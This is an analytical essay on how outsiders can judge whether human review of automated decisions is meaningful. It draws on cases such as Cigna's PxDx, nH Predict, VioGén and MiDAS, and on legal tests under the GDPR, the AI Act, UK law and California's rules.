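Journalists, claimants' lawyers and regulators rarely see the results of seeded cases or blind second reviews, so they usually have to judge a review from indirect evidence, such as how long each decision took, how often staff changed the output and what happened on appeal. Some of this evidence is nearly conclusive, but some would also fit a careful review of an accurate system. Several of the best-documented systems use fixed rules or questionnaires instead of machine learning, but they raise the same question of whether the human review is meaningful.

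### 1.2 seconds per claim

Many US states require a doctor to review a claim before a health insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In 2023, ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers, had denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Their system, PxDx, checked whether the diagnosis on each claim was one for which Cigna would pay for the procedure. Former employees said that doctors signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files.

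Cigna's doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each of 300,000 claims, or 100 hours in total, so they could have reviewed few of them carefully. Even if they had spent all of that time on the hardest claims, at six minutes each, they could have reviewed only 1,000. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in the two months. Spending a minute on each would have taken about 2,000 hours, roughly a year of full-time work. Cigna also sent its medical directors monthly scorecards that showed how fast they had cleared these cases.

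The timing does not show that the denials were wrong. Alan Muney, the former paediatrician who led the system's development, said it was a cheap way to find claims that Cigna had a right to deny. If a policy covers a test only for certain diagnoses, comparing the test code with the diagnosis code may be enough to decide a claim. But in one case, Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that had confirmed a patient's vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the patient had no previously documented deficiency, although a deficiency can hardly be documented without a test. An outside doctor overturned the decision seven months after the test.

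Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings. It denied that doctors could reject claims without examining them, but declined to give details. It also said these reviews happen after treatment, so they do not stop anyone from getting care.

A 2014 internal presentation fits poorly with the stated purpose. Cigna was then paying every claim for a certain nerve test without review. It expected that adding the test to the list would let it deny 17,800 claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. Former executives said that processing a denial in the usual way could cost a few hundred dollars. If a proper review costs more than the denial saves, the insurer has little reason to do one. An outsider can compare these amounts without seeing any logs.

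### Staff held to a predicted number

NaviHealth, which UnitedHealth Group bought in 2020, manages nursing-home care for Medicare Advantage plans, the privately run alternative to the US government's health insurance for older people. Its nH Predict tool predicts how long a patient will need to stay by comparing them with six million others in a database.

In a 2023 article for the health news site STAT, Ross and Herman describe an 85-year-old woman with a shattered shoulder. The tool predicted that she could leave after 16.6 days. Her insurer, a NaviHealth client, stopped paying on the 17th day, when she still could not dress herself or go to the bathroom without help. Two days before the denial, a NaviHealth medical director had cited the prediction in concluding that she no longer qualified. A federal judge later called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative".

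In this case, a prediction reached a reviewer and became part of the reasons for a denial. Staff targets are evidence of a wider practice. According to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *STAT's 'Denied by AI' series a model of solid investigative journalism* (2024), NaviHealth told case managers to keep stays within 3% of the predicted days, and later within 1%. The Online Journalism Awards' *Denied by AI* page describes the 1% figure as an overall target and adds that employees who did not stay close to the predictions risked dismissal.

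An overall target leaves only a little room for exceptions. Suppose a case manager has 100 patients with predicted stays of 17 days each, or 1,700 days in total. A margin of 1% is 17 days, so one patient who needs to stay twice as long as predicted uses it up unless others leave early. Even a model that is right on average will be wrong about many individual patients, and this target discourages staff from correcting those errors.

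UnitedHealth disputes that the tool decides anything. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) says that about 2,000 care coordinators can approve care but not deny it. It says that only physicians, of whom NaviHealth has about 122, can deny care, and that they do so without relying on nH Predict. According to the memorandum, coordinators use the predictions to plan for a patient's discharge and to help decide when to check whether the stay should continue, but they make the final decision on those dates.

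Even on this account, a prediction can influence when a doctor considers ending a patient's coverage. A patient whose case comes up on day 15 instead of day 25 can lose coverage earlier, even if the doctor never sees the prediction. But a doctor who applies Medicare's criteria properly should approve coverage for a patient who still needs daily skilled care, whatever the date. It would therefore help to know how often physicians approve coverage in the cases coordinators refer to them, and whether denials cluster around the predicted discharge date.

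Denial rates are weaker evidence. The U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024) examined UnitedHealthcare and two other insurers. Economy for Everyone's *AI and Claims & Eligibility Systems* (2026) reports that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for skilled nursing facilities rose from 1.4% in 2019 to 12.6% in 2022, but acknowledges that nobody has shown that nH Predict was the main cause. The company could also have changed its instructions to doctors or begun to review more requests.

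### The lawsuit over nH Predict

Families of patients sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. In February 2025, a judge dismissed most of their claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but let two contract claims continue. Those two claims depend on whether UnitedHealth kept its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), issued in March, requires the company to hand over documents on how nH Predict works, what it was meant to achieve, and care coordinators' performance evaluations, pay and discipline. The company must also produce records from the internal board that oversees its use of AI. The court put off deciding whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions.

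In its September *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), UnitedHealth Group denied the central allegations and noted that the court had not certified the case as a class action. In its earlier *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota had given the families until 31 December 2026 to request certification and expected the case to be ready for trial about a year later. The court has since extended one deadline and asked both sides to propose changes to others, so these dates may move. It has not yet ruled on whether the reviews were genuine.

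### Almost no overrides

From 2014, Polish job centres used a computerised questionnaire to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. Staff could change the profile, and the labour ministry presented the system as an aid to their judgement. According to the digital-rights group Panoptykon, staff changed the profile in only 0.58% of cases.

A low override rate could mean that staff approved everything, but it also fits a model that is nearly always right. Anyone with an independent estimate of the model's error rate can narrow this down, because

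catch rate ≤ override rate / error rate

If 5% of the Polish profiles were wrong, staff caught at most 12% of the errors (0.58 / 5), even if every change they made was correct. Staff could have caught every error only if the questionnaire was right at least 99.4% of the time, which is hard to believe of a 24-question form about someone's job prospects. But there was no agreed correct profile to compare with, and staff who disagreed with a profile might have changed the answers they typed in, which would not show up in a count of changed profiles.

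Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled in 2018 that the government needed a firmer legal basis for the data it collected to profile jobseekers. Poland abolished the profiles in 2019 and left job-centre staff to choose suitable help without them.

Spain's VioGén system estimates the risk that a woman who has reported domestic violence will be attacked again, and the risk level affects how much police protection she gets. An outside audit by the Eticas Foundation, published in 2022, found that officers left the automatic risk level unchanged in 95% of cases. They could raise it but not lower it. Spain's interior ministry defends the system as an aid to officers, who can add what they learn from the woman and the scene.

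The same bound is less conclusive here. If the system set the level too low in 5% of cases, officers might have caught all of these errors, but if it did so in 20%, they caught at most a quarter. An outsider would have to find out how often women with low scores were attacked again, and account for attacks on women with high scores that police protection may have prevented.

In January 2025, Spain introduced VioGén 2, which removed the lowest category, "unappreciated" risk, so every woman in the system now starts with at least a low risk level. This reduces the harm from one kind of error without relying on officers to notice it, but it does not show whether officers have become more willing to disagree with the system's ratings.

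### A flag without a reason

The Dutch tax administration used a self-learning model to find applications for childcare benefits that might contain errors or fraud. Officials then checked the applications with the highest risk scores by hand. In its 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines*, Amnesty International found that these officials received no information about why the model had given an application a high score.

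One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. An official who knew that nationality had raised the score could have objected. Without being told why the score was high, the official knew only that the family had been flagged as suspicious, and might search the file until they found a missing signature or a small mistake in the hours of care. At the time, the tax administration often reclaimed a whole year's benefits over such mistakes.

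Withholding the reason for an output is not always a bad sign. Explanations can make people more likely to accept wrong outputs, so an office might withhold them to get an independent judgement. This works only if reviewers have other evidence, as the hotline workers in Allegheny County did, and do not expect every flagged person to have done something wrong.

The Dutch data protection authority concluded in 2020 that the model's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. Ministers accepted its findings, and the tax administration stopped using the model that year. Human review had not exposed the discrimination, which was hard to see in any single application.

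### Michigan with and without people

Michigan's MiDAS system offers a rare comparison between automated fraud findings and findings that involved staff. The 93% error rate mentioned earlier comes from a first batch of about 22,000 automated findings. By 2017, the state's unemployment agency had rechecked all 62,784 fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015:

| | Fraud findings | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
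| Fully automated | 40,195 | 85% |
| Some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

If the two groups had started out alike, staff would have removed most of the wrong flags. Of every 1,000 flags, 850 would have been wrong and 150 right. To cut the share of wrong findings to 44% without dropping any of the right ones, staff would have had to remove about 732 of the 850 wrong flags, or 86%.

But staff may have seen a different mix of cases, with more from people who had replied to the agency's questionnaire or more with real evidence of fraud. If 44% of the flags in these cases were wrong before anyone looked at them, staff could have approved every one and produced the same result. The comparison is therefore consistent with staff catching anywhere from none to 86% of the wrong flags, or more if they also dropped some correct ones.

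"Some human involvement" could mean anything from a full investigation to a few clicks. It was not enough to make the findings reliable, since almost 10,000 people whose cases had some human involvement were wrongly accused. The agency stopped making fully automated fraud findings in 2015 and later refunded money it had wrongly collected.

### What successful appeals can show

Appeals provide a second opinion on some decisions, and in Medicare Advantage they often succeed. Insurers in these plans require doctors to request approval in advance for many treatments. In 2024, patients and doctors appealed 11.5% of denials, and insurers overturned 80.7% of the denials they appealed, according to figures from the health-policy organisation KFF cited by Economy for Everyone. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, reports 3.2 million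 denials in 2023, with about 12% appealed and more than 80% of those overturned.

It is tempting to conclude that four in five denials are wrong. But of every 1,000 denials, patients and doctors appealed 115 and won about 93. Nobody knows from these figures how many of the other 885 were wrong. If every successful appeal corrected a mistake and every failed one was rightly refused, the error rate for all denials depends almost entirely on the ones nobody appealed:

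| Wrong denials among those nobody appealed | Wrong denials overall |
|---|---|
| None | 9% |
| 10% | 18% |
| 50% | 54% |
| All | 98% |

People are probably more likely to appeal when they have a strong case, which would make the overall error rate lower than 80.7%. But some people with strong cases are too ill to appeal or never learn that they can. Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal PxDx denials, most of which involved bills of a few hundred dollars.

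An appeal may succeed even if the reviewer made no mistake, because the doctor sent a missing document or the insurer decided that a dispute was not worth the cost. An appeal against a wrong denial can also fail. Ross and Herman describe a woman with a broken leg who lost her first two appeals before a judge ordered her insurer to pay for her nursing-home stay in full.

The lawsuit's claim that nH Predict has a "90% error rate" has the same problem. As Potter explains, it is based on the share of appealed denials that patients won, and the families allege that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. At those rates, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals. The reversals would be good evidence that those 18 patients should have had coverage, but very little evidence about the 9,980 denials that patients didn't appeal.

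Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal's *Blumenthal & Hawley Press Medicare Advantage Insurers About Refusal of Care* summarises newer figures on nursing facilities from the US health department's inspector general. According to the two senators' summary, Humana denied 13.5% of requests for admission in June 2024, up from 6.3% in 2022, and almost all the initial denials were later overturned. The summary does not make clear whether this means almost all denials or only almost all of those that patients appealed. If almost all denials were overturned, few unappealed denials would remain to worry about, and the review was clearly failing. If the statement covers only appealed denials, the figures, like KFF's, don't show how many of the unappealed ones were wrong.

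A random sample avoids the problem. For a report published in 2022, the inspector general had experts re-examine 250 denied requests from one week in June 2019, whether or not anyone had appealed. Of these, 13% met Medicare's coverage rules and should probably have been approved. This is far below the reversal rate on appeal, but the sample covered many kinds of care and is now old, so the share of mistaken denials for nursing-home stays in 2026 could be much larger.

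### Which records to ask for

Review time is the strongest of these signs when the total is too short for anyone to have opened the files. A target that penalises staff for departing from a prediction is strong evidence of pressure, but establishing whether staff gave in to it requires examining their decisions. The other signs cannot support a conclusion without more information.

| Sign | Innocent explanation | Record that would help |
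|---|---|---|
| A few seconds per case | The outcome follows from a simple rule that needs no judgement | Time and files opened for each decision, and the duties the office gave reviewers |
| Targets tied to the model's number | Managers use the target for planning and do not enforce it | Performance reviews, bonuses, warnings and dismissals |
| Almost no overrides | The model is very accurate | True outcomes for a random sample, including cases where staff agreed |
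| No reason given for a flag | The office wants an independent judgement | The screen and documents reviewers see, and their training |
| Many successful appeals | People appeal only the clearest mistakes, or send new evidence | A fresh review of randomly chosen decisions that nobody appealed |

The Minnesota court's order is a useful model for such a request. It covers training materials, incentives and internal oversight, and goes back to 2017, before UnitedHealthcare started using nH Predict, so the families can compare practices before and after the change. The court refused to order the release of the source code, but the code matters less for judging the review, because it can show how the tool makes a prediction but not what a doctor did with it.

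Blumenthal and Hawley also ask Humana how many patients won an appeal against the end of their nursing-home coverage and then received another notice ending it, and how soon it came. If new notices regularly arrive within days, although the patients' condition has not changed, the insurer is probably not using successful appeals to correct its decisions.

Operators rarely publish data on these signs. Economy for Everyone found no disclosed override rates for the systems it examined. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 such policies and argues that they create a false sense of security and let agencies shift blame to junior staff. Green proposes requiring an agency to publish evidence that its form of oversight works, and to get public approval, before it uses an algorithm.

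Green's view that people cannot reliably perform this oversight is too sweeping, given what workers achieved in Allegheny County and Colorado. But the proposal puts the burden of proof on the agency, which has the records and can run the tests. An outsider should ask for both the pre-launch results and the most recent ones, and for the number of cases each percentage is based on.

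## Legal tests of meaningful human involvement

Many laws on automated decisions apply only when no person takes a real part in the decision. An organisation may avoid a ban, an audit or a duty to give notice by showing that a person decided, so it has a reason to add a reviewer even if the reviewer changes nothing. Lawmakers, courts and regulators have therefore had to define what taking a real part means. Their definitions mostly cover the reviewer's position and working conditions, and rarely how many errors the reviewer catches.

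### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. An organisation may automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automation must include suitable safeguards.

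Human involvement before a decision can take that decision outside Article 22, while human intervention afterwards is a safeguard for a decision that software has already made. The Dutch data protection regulator's draft, *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), notes that people have a right to intervention after an automated decision, but it was not written specifically for that situation.

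A token reviewer can leave claimants worse off than no reviewer. An office that admits its software stops payments needs a law with safeguards for claimants. But if an officer signs every stop without reading it and nobody challenges this, the office treats the decisions as human and claimants lose those safeguards.

Under European regulators' 2018 guidelines, a reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. If staff routinely apply an automatically generated profile without influencing the result, the decision still counts as solely automated. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from Spain's regulator, the AEPD, recommends a similar assessment of a person's authority, competence, capacity, diligence and independence. Diligence is a useful addition because a reviewer with full formal powers may still never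 read the case files.

### When the score is the decision

In the SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice had to decide whether a probability could itself count as a decision. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. The applicant asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had reached the score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but withheld the weights as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

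On 7 December 2023, the Court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to refusal. The Court was also worried that applicants would lack protection if only the lender had made a decision, because they would have to ask the lender for an explanation, and the lender did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

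Under the ruling, an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by showing its staff a number instead of an instruction. The same probability may be an automated decision at one lender and background information at another, depending on how each uses it.

The Court did not say how strongly a lender may rely on a score. A refusal rate of nearly 100% for low scores suggests heavy reliance, but lenders who assess each applicant carefully might also refuse nearly all of them if the score is very accurate. Better evidence would show whether a different score would have changed the decision. A lender could test this by randomly choosing which of two models' scores its staff see, as Lee and colleagues did with university admissions, though the ruling does not require such a test.

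In a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the Court added in February 2025 that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a complex formula is not enough. This right applies only if the decision is automated under Article 22, so how an organisation describes its human reviewers can also determine how much it has to explain.

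### Drivers dismissed for fraud

Uber deactivated the accounts of several drivers after its software detected signs of fraud. The company said a specialist team had reviewed the cases and made the decisions, and a court in Amsterdam accepted this in 2021. On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed and described the human involvement as not much more than "a purely symbolic act".

The appeal court found that Uber had not shown that its employees had a real influence on the decisions. It considered what Uber had disclosed about their qualifications and whether anyone had spoken to the drivers. A driver cannot see how long an employee looked at a file or what was on the screen, so a company that relies on human review has to produce evidence of it.

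In a ruling the same day on the ride-hailing company Ola, the court treated fraud probability scores and earnings profiles as part of automated decisions about drivers' work. As in the SCHUFA case, these predictions and classifications had consequences for the people they described.

These cases concerned companies that relied heavily on software, but many public bodies use it in less obvious ways. *When is a decision automated* (Palmiotto, 2024) examines systems used in migration and asylum and argues that legal definitions do not cover the many systems that assist officials without fully replacing them. A caseworker who reads a whole asylum file after seeing a "high risk" label has probably taken part in the decision, so Article 22 offers the applicant little protection even though the label may have changed the result.

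### Proposed changes to Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The new wording would say when automated decisions are allowed, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. AK Europa, the Brussels office of Austria's labour chamber, says in *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026) that the Commission wants to move away from a general ban and make automated decisions easier. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, also objects to the shift away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

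National governments resisted part of this. In April 2026, the country chairing their negotiations proposed a compromise that kept the prohibition and its exceptions, according to the explanatory note in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026). A draft that the Council of the EU (2026) circulated in May keeps the clarification that a company could automate a decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could also have made it. If several automated methods were equally effective, the company should use the least intrusive one.

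That clarification would help a lender more than a benefits office, which does not usually pay people under a contract. The benefits office would still need a law authorising its automated decisions.

Member states agreed their negotiating position on the whole package in October 2026. Final talks cannot begin until the European Parliament also has a position (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). Parliament expected to have one in February 2027 (Rudl, 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*). That date may slip because a split in Parliament's largest group has since paused its negotiations, according to *Digital Omnibus*, an article by the Swedish employers' federation Svenskt Näringsliv. For now, the existing Article 22 applies.

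### The UK definition

The UK has changed its version of the GDPR. Under the new Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone.

Unlike the EU, the UK now allows most solely automated decisions if the organisation tells people about the decision and lets them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

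The ICO mainly asks whether a person can influence the decision before it takes effect and has the authority, discretion and competence to change it. Involvement is not meaningful if the person applies the system's output without considering whether it is appropriate. In 2026, the ICO published draft guidance on the new provisions for consultation.

The ICO had also examined how employers used automated recruitment tools. Most said that the tools only supported their decisions, because hiring managers reviewed the scores and chose candidates by hand. The evidence suggested otherwise, as managers with many applications tended to look at the best scores and were unlikely to review the others.

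In one of the ICO's case studies, a tool labels candidates red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review every score and can open every candidate's answers. In practice, the manager concentrates on the green candidates, reviews some of the amber ones and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO counts these rejections as solely automated decisions, although the manager clicked the button and had all the necessary information.

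The test therefore applies to each decision, not to the process as a whole. Two people can apply for the same job on the same day, and a human may decide only the application with the better score. The ICO also does not count experts' design of the scoring model as human involvement in the decision, because they did that work long before anyone applied and could not change the result for a particular candidate.

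Employers can either make sure that a person is meaningfully involved in the decision about every candidate, or accept that the decisions are automated and provide the safeguards. The second option may be more honest for a company with thousands of applicants and two hiring managers. The ICO cites a survey of 1,000 UK recruitment and personnel staff by the background-checking company Zinc, in which 37% said they had automated rejections entirely.

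### The EU AI Act

The AI Act works differently from the GDPR. Its rules for high-risk uses require human oversight, and adding a person to the process usually does not take a system outside those rules. The European Commission lists some systems that control access to essential public services as high-risk, and the Act specifically covers systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce or withdraw benefits. The Act makes an exception for some systems that do minor preparatory work and do not materially influence decisions, but not for systems that profile people. The benefits office's model would therefore be high-risk even if officers reviewed every claim.

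Article 14 requires the system's provider to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. As appropriate to the risk, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- intervene in its operation or stop it.

Most of these abilities depend on the workplace as well as the software. A provider can add an override button, but a manager decides whether an officer has time to use it. Article 26 therefore requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that deployers also decide how to measure reviewers' productivity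 and handle disagreements.

Awareness of automation bias is the weakest requirement on Article 14's list, because a provider could argue that a general warning in its manual is enough to meet it. A similar warning failed to protect the students in Skitka's flight experiment.

The division of duties can also leave the overseer without enough information about the system. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) describes recruitment systems that include a general-purpose model from another company. The provider of the recruitment system is responsible for its compliance but may not get enough technical detail about the model inside it. The employer then knows even less about when the system is likely to fail, but its hiring managers still have to oversee it.

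The main rules for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for most stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the European Parliament's research service. One reason was a delay in writing the technical standards that would let providers show compliance. By October 2026, the only available standard covered quality management.

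Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and argues that the EU has only gained time. Raposo objects that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too strict. People who think they are too lenient could also object to the delay, since it leaves claimants without the Act's oversight requirements for another 16 months. The GDPR still applies to claimants during that time.

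### California's three questions

California's privacy regulator completed its rules on automated decision-making technology in September 2025. Businesses that already use this technology must comply by 1 January 2027. The rules cover significant decisions in areas such as jobs, housing, loans and health care. They give people the right to be notified, to get information and, in many cases, to opt out.

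The rules apply to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, which means that the business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. For human involvement to count, the reviewer must meet three conditions:

- know how to interpret and use the output to make the decision;
- review and analyse the output and any other relevant information;
- have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

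The second condition makes this one of the clearest tests because it describes something the reviewer has to do. A reviewer who looks only at the score when other relevant information is available does not meet it. But the condition does not require the reviewer to be good at the analysis, so someone who reads both a payslip and a score and is then swayed by the score may satisfy all three conditions.

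A business can also avoid offering an opt-out in some cases if it lets people appeal to a qualified human reviewer who can overturn the decision. Colorado's 2024 act, which the state in 2025 postponed to June 2026, similarly provided for an appeal against an adverse decision, with human review if technically feasible. Reviewing only appeals costs less than reviewing every case, but it helps only those who appeal, and the Medicare Advantage figures suggest that most people do not.

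### New York City's hiring law

New York City has enforced its law on automated hiring tools since July 2023. The law requires employers to commission a yearly bias audit, publish a summary and notify candidates, but it covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". The city's rules define this phrase narrowly, so an employer can stay outside the law by treating a score as just one factor among several.

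Employers decide for themselves whether their tools are covered. Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked 391 employers and found published audits for only 18 and notices for 13. They could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because some may have had no covered tool. To find out, a regulator would need to see how managers use the scores, which is the same evidence a court needs under Article 22.

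In an audit published in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported that the responsible city agency had reviewed 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. A test based on human discretion is of little use if the regulator does not verify the employer's answer.

### Doctors who must make the denial

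Some US states reserve particular decisions for professionals instead of setting a general test. In California, since January 2025, only a doctor or another qualified health professional may deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. An insurer's software must consider the patient's own medical history and circumstances, and may not rely only on data about groups. Arizona requires a medical director to review such a denial individually, using independent medical judgement and not relying solely on a recommendation from another source. Texas goes further and prohibits automated systems from making an adverse decision "wholly or partly".

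The Texas wording does not make clear what it means for a system to make part of a decision. An insurer could say that its software only selects claims for a doctor to examine. Arizona's requirement is easier to apply to batch signatures like those at Cigna, where doctors did not have time to review each case. But when doctors take several minutes, it is hard for an outsider to judge whether they formed an independent view or adopted the software's.

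### When software for doctors is a medical device

US rules on medical software depend on what the software outputs and whether a clinician can check it. A 2016 law exempts some clinical decision support from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the software must not analyse medical images or certain signals, and must use medical information to support or provide recommendations to a health professional. It must also let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

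In its 2022 guidance, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) interpreted this exemption narrowly. It expected software to offer recommendations for a clinician to weigh, and treated a specific diagnosis, a directive or a risk score for a particular disease as a sign that the software was a device. The FDA relaxed this position in January 2026. It no longer intends to enforce device requirements for software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate, provided the software meets the other conditions.

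The change removes an artificial requirement, because listing a second drug when only one is suitable would not give a doctor more freedom. But a single recommendation makes it easier to accept an error, so the doctor's ability to check the reasons matters more. In an emergency, the doctor may have no time to check them.

The exemption requires that clinicians be able to check the recommendation, but not that they actually do so. Experiments on explanations have had mixed results, which suggests that this requirement is a weak guarantee of meaningful review. The FDA's approach is sounder for software that points doctors to a laboratory result they can open than for software that displays a plausible written explanation.

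### What the tests require

The table compares four of the general tests, including how regulators and courts have interpreted them.

| | EU: GDPR Article 22 | UK: Article 22A | EU: AI Act Articles 14 and 26 | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | Able to judge whether to change the decision | Competent to alter the decision | Trained, and able to interpret the output and know its limits | Knows how to interpret and use the output |
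| Authority | Can change the decision | Has authority and discretion to alter it | Can override the output or stop the system | Can make or change the decision |
| Information | Considers all relevant data | Enough to judge whether the output is appropriate | Instructions and an output the overseer can interpret | Analyses the output and other relevant information |
| Time | No minimum | No minimum, but the ICO expects a manageable caseload | No minimum, but the deployer must provide support | No minimum |
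| Proof | The organisation must be able to show that it complies | The organisation must be able to show that it complies | Technical documents and logs; public bodies must also assess the effects on people's rights | The definition sets no measure of performance |

None of these tests sets a minimum review time or a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. Cases differ too much for a fixed review time to make sense, but the lack of any requirement to measure errors is harder to defend. The EDPS includes error-detection rates in its 2026 checklist but says the checklist is not a formal test of compliance.

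### The benefits office under two tests

Suppose the benefits office reviews its 650 monthly flags in one of two ways. In the quick review, an officer spends 30 seconds on each "stop payment" recommendation and signs nearly all of them. In the fuller review, the skilled officer from the earlier example spends six minutes on each flag, compares the form with a payslip and can clear the claim. This officer clears 310 flags and stops 340 payments, 196 of them wrongly.

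Stopping a benefit has a legal effect under the GDPR. The quick review is probably solely automated, because the officer cannot open the payslip in 30 seconds and hardly ever changes the result. A court could also follow SCHUFA and treat the model's output as the decision. The contract exception does not apply, and consent is doubtful when someone depends on the office for their income. The office would therefore need a law that authorised stopping benefits automatically and protected claimants.

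The fuller review is much more likely to fall outside Article 22. The officer considers evidence from outside the model and clears almost half of the flags, so the office does not seem to draw on the output as strongly as lenders did on SCHUFA's score. However, a court that saw only the override rate might accept a worthless review, because random clearances can produce the same rate.

The office must also consider the 9,350 claims that its model does not flag. If the software pays them without an officer's involvement, those payments are automated decisions with legal effects too, even though the claimants are unlikely to complain. The law that authorises the payments should cover these decisions.

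California's rules apply to businesses, so they would not bind a public office, but their three conditions are easy to try out:

| | Quick review | Fuller review |
|---|---|---|
| Knows how to interpret and use the output | Possibly, after training | Yes, after training |
| Analyses the output and other relevant information | No | Yes |
| Has authority to change the decision | Yes, on paper | Yes |
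| Counts as human involvement | No | Yes |

Both tests distinguish sensibly between the two designs. But the fuller review passes both even though it wrongly stops 196 payments a month, and it would still pass if the officer caught only a third of the wrong flags.

It may also fail for some claimants. If the office's logs show that 5% of the 340 stops took only a few seconds, 17 people got a decision that was probably solely automated, regardless of the written procedure. The ICO's reasoning about red candidates would apply to them. The office should send those claims back for a proper review before the payments stop.

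### Green's objection

Green's survey of 41 policies, 23 of them laws or bills, found three approaches to human oversight. Some policies restrict solely automated decisions, some require that a person be able to overrule the system, and some require that the person's involvement be meaningful. Green argues that all three rest on the untested assumption that people can oversee these systems. Most of the research he reviewed suggested that they cannot do so reliably.

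Green also thinks that human oversight leaves claimants worse off, because it makes a faulty system look acceptable. A legislature that would refuse to let software stop people's benefits may agree once it hears that an officer will approve each stop. The officer then takes the blame for errors, and nobody asks whether the agency should have bought the system.

Green proposes what he calls institutional oversight, rather than banning government algorithms or letting them decide alone. In the first stage, an agency would have to justify in writing why an algorithm is suitable for the decision, with evidence that it improves human decisions and that the proposed oversight works. If the algorithm violates basic rights or is untrustworthy, the agency should not use it, even with a human reviewer. In the second stage, the agency would publish its case, and it could use the algorithm only after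 public review and approval.

People sometimes oversee algorithms well, as child-welfare workers in Allegheny County and Colorado did. These cases weaken the claim that people cannot do so, but they do not weaken Green's demand for evidence, because a legislature cannot assume that another agency's staff will do as well. Most of the laws described here do not require the agency to check whether its staff can.

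An agency can also defend human involvement on grounds other than accuracy, such as respecting dignity and giving reasons, which Crootof and colleagues include among its purposes. Someone about to lose their income may reasonably want a person to listen, even if the officer corrects few errors. Green's objection still applies if the agency presents the officer as protection against a bad model. The agency would have to say what the officer is there for and provide some other protection against errors.

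Courts and regulators have also become less willing to accept a person's mere presence as meaningful involvement. The SCHUFA and Uber rulings and the UK's definition all came after Green's article. An agency that relies on a reviewer's signature now runs a greater risk of losing in court. But a ruling usually comes years after people have lost their jobs or benefits, and only if somebody can afford to sue, whereas the approval Green proposes would come before the harm.

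His proposal also has weaknesses. Public approval could become another rubber stamp, especially if elected officials have no technical advice and the agency has already paid for the software. Evidence from before the launch can also go out of date when the model or the caseload changes. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* argues for continuous and rigorous assessment of whether human control works, and warns that without it, oversight could leave the people affected worse off. Such assessment would fill a gap in Green's two stages if agencies also had to publish the later results.

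Article 27 of the AI Act already requires something similar to part of the first stage. Before using a high-risk system, a public body must assess its effects on people's rights and describe how human oversight will work. The body does not have to obtain public approval or prove that the oversight catches errors.

Seeded cases would take the benefits office only a few hours a month, though cost is a fair concern for small agencies. Green's proposal would require the office to tell the public that more than half of the payments its officers stop should have continued. Elected officials might well refuse to approve that system, even though its review would meet all three of California's conditions.
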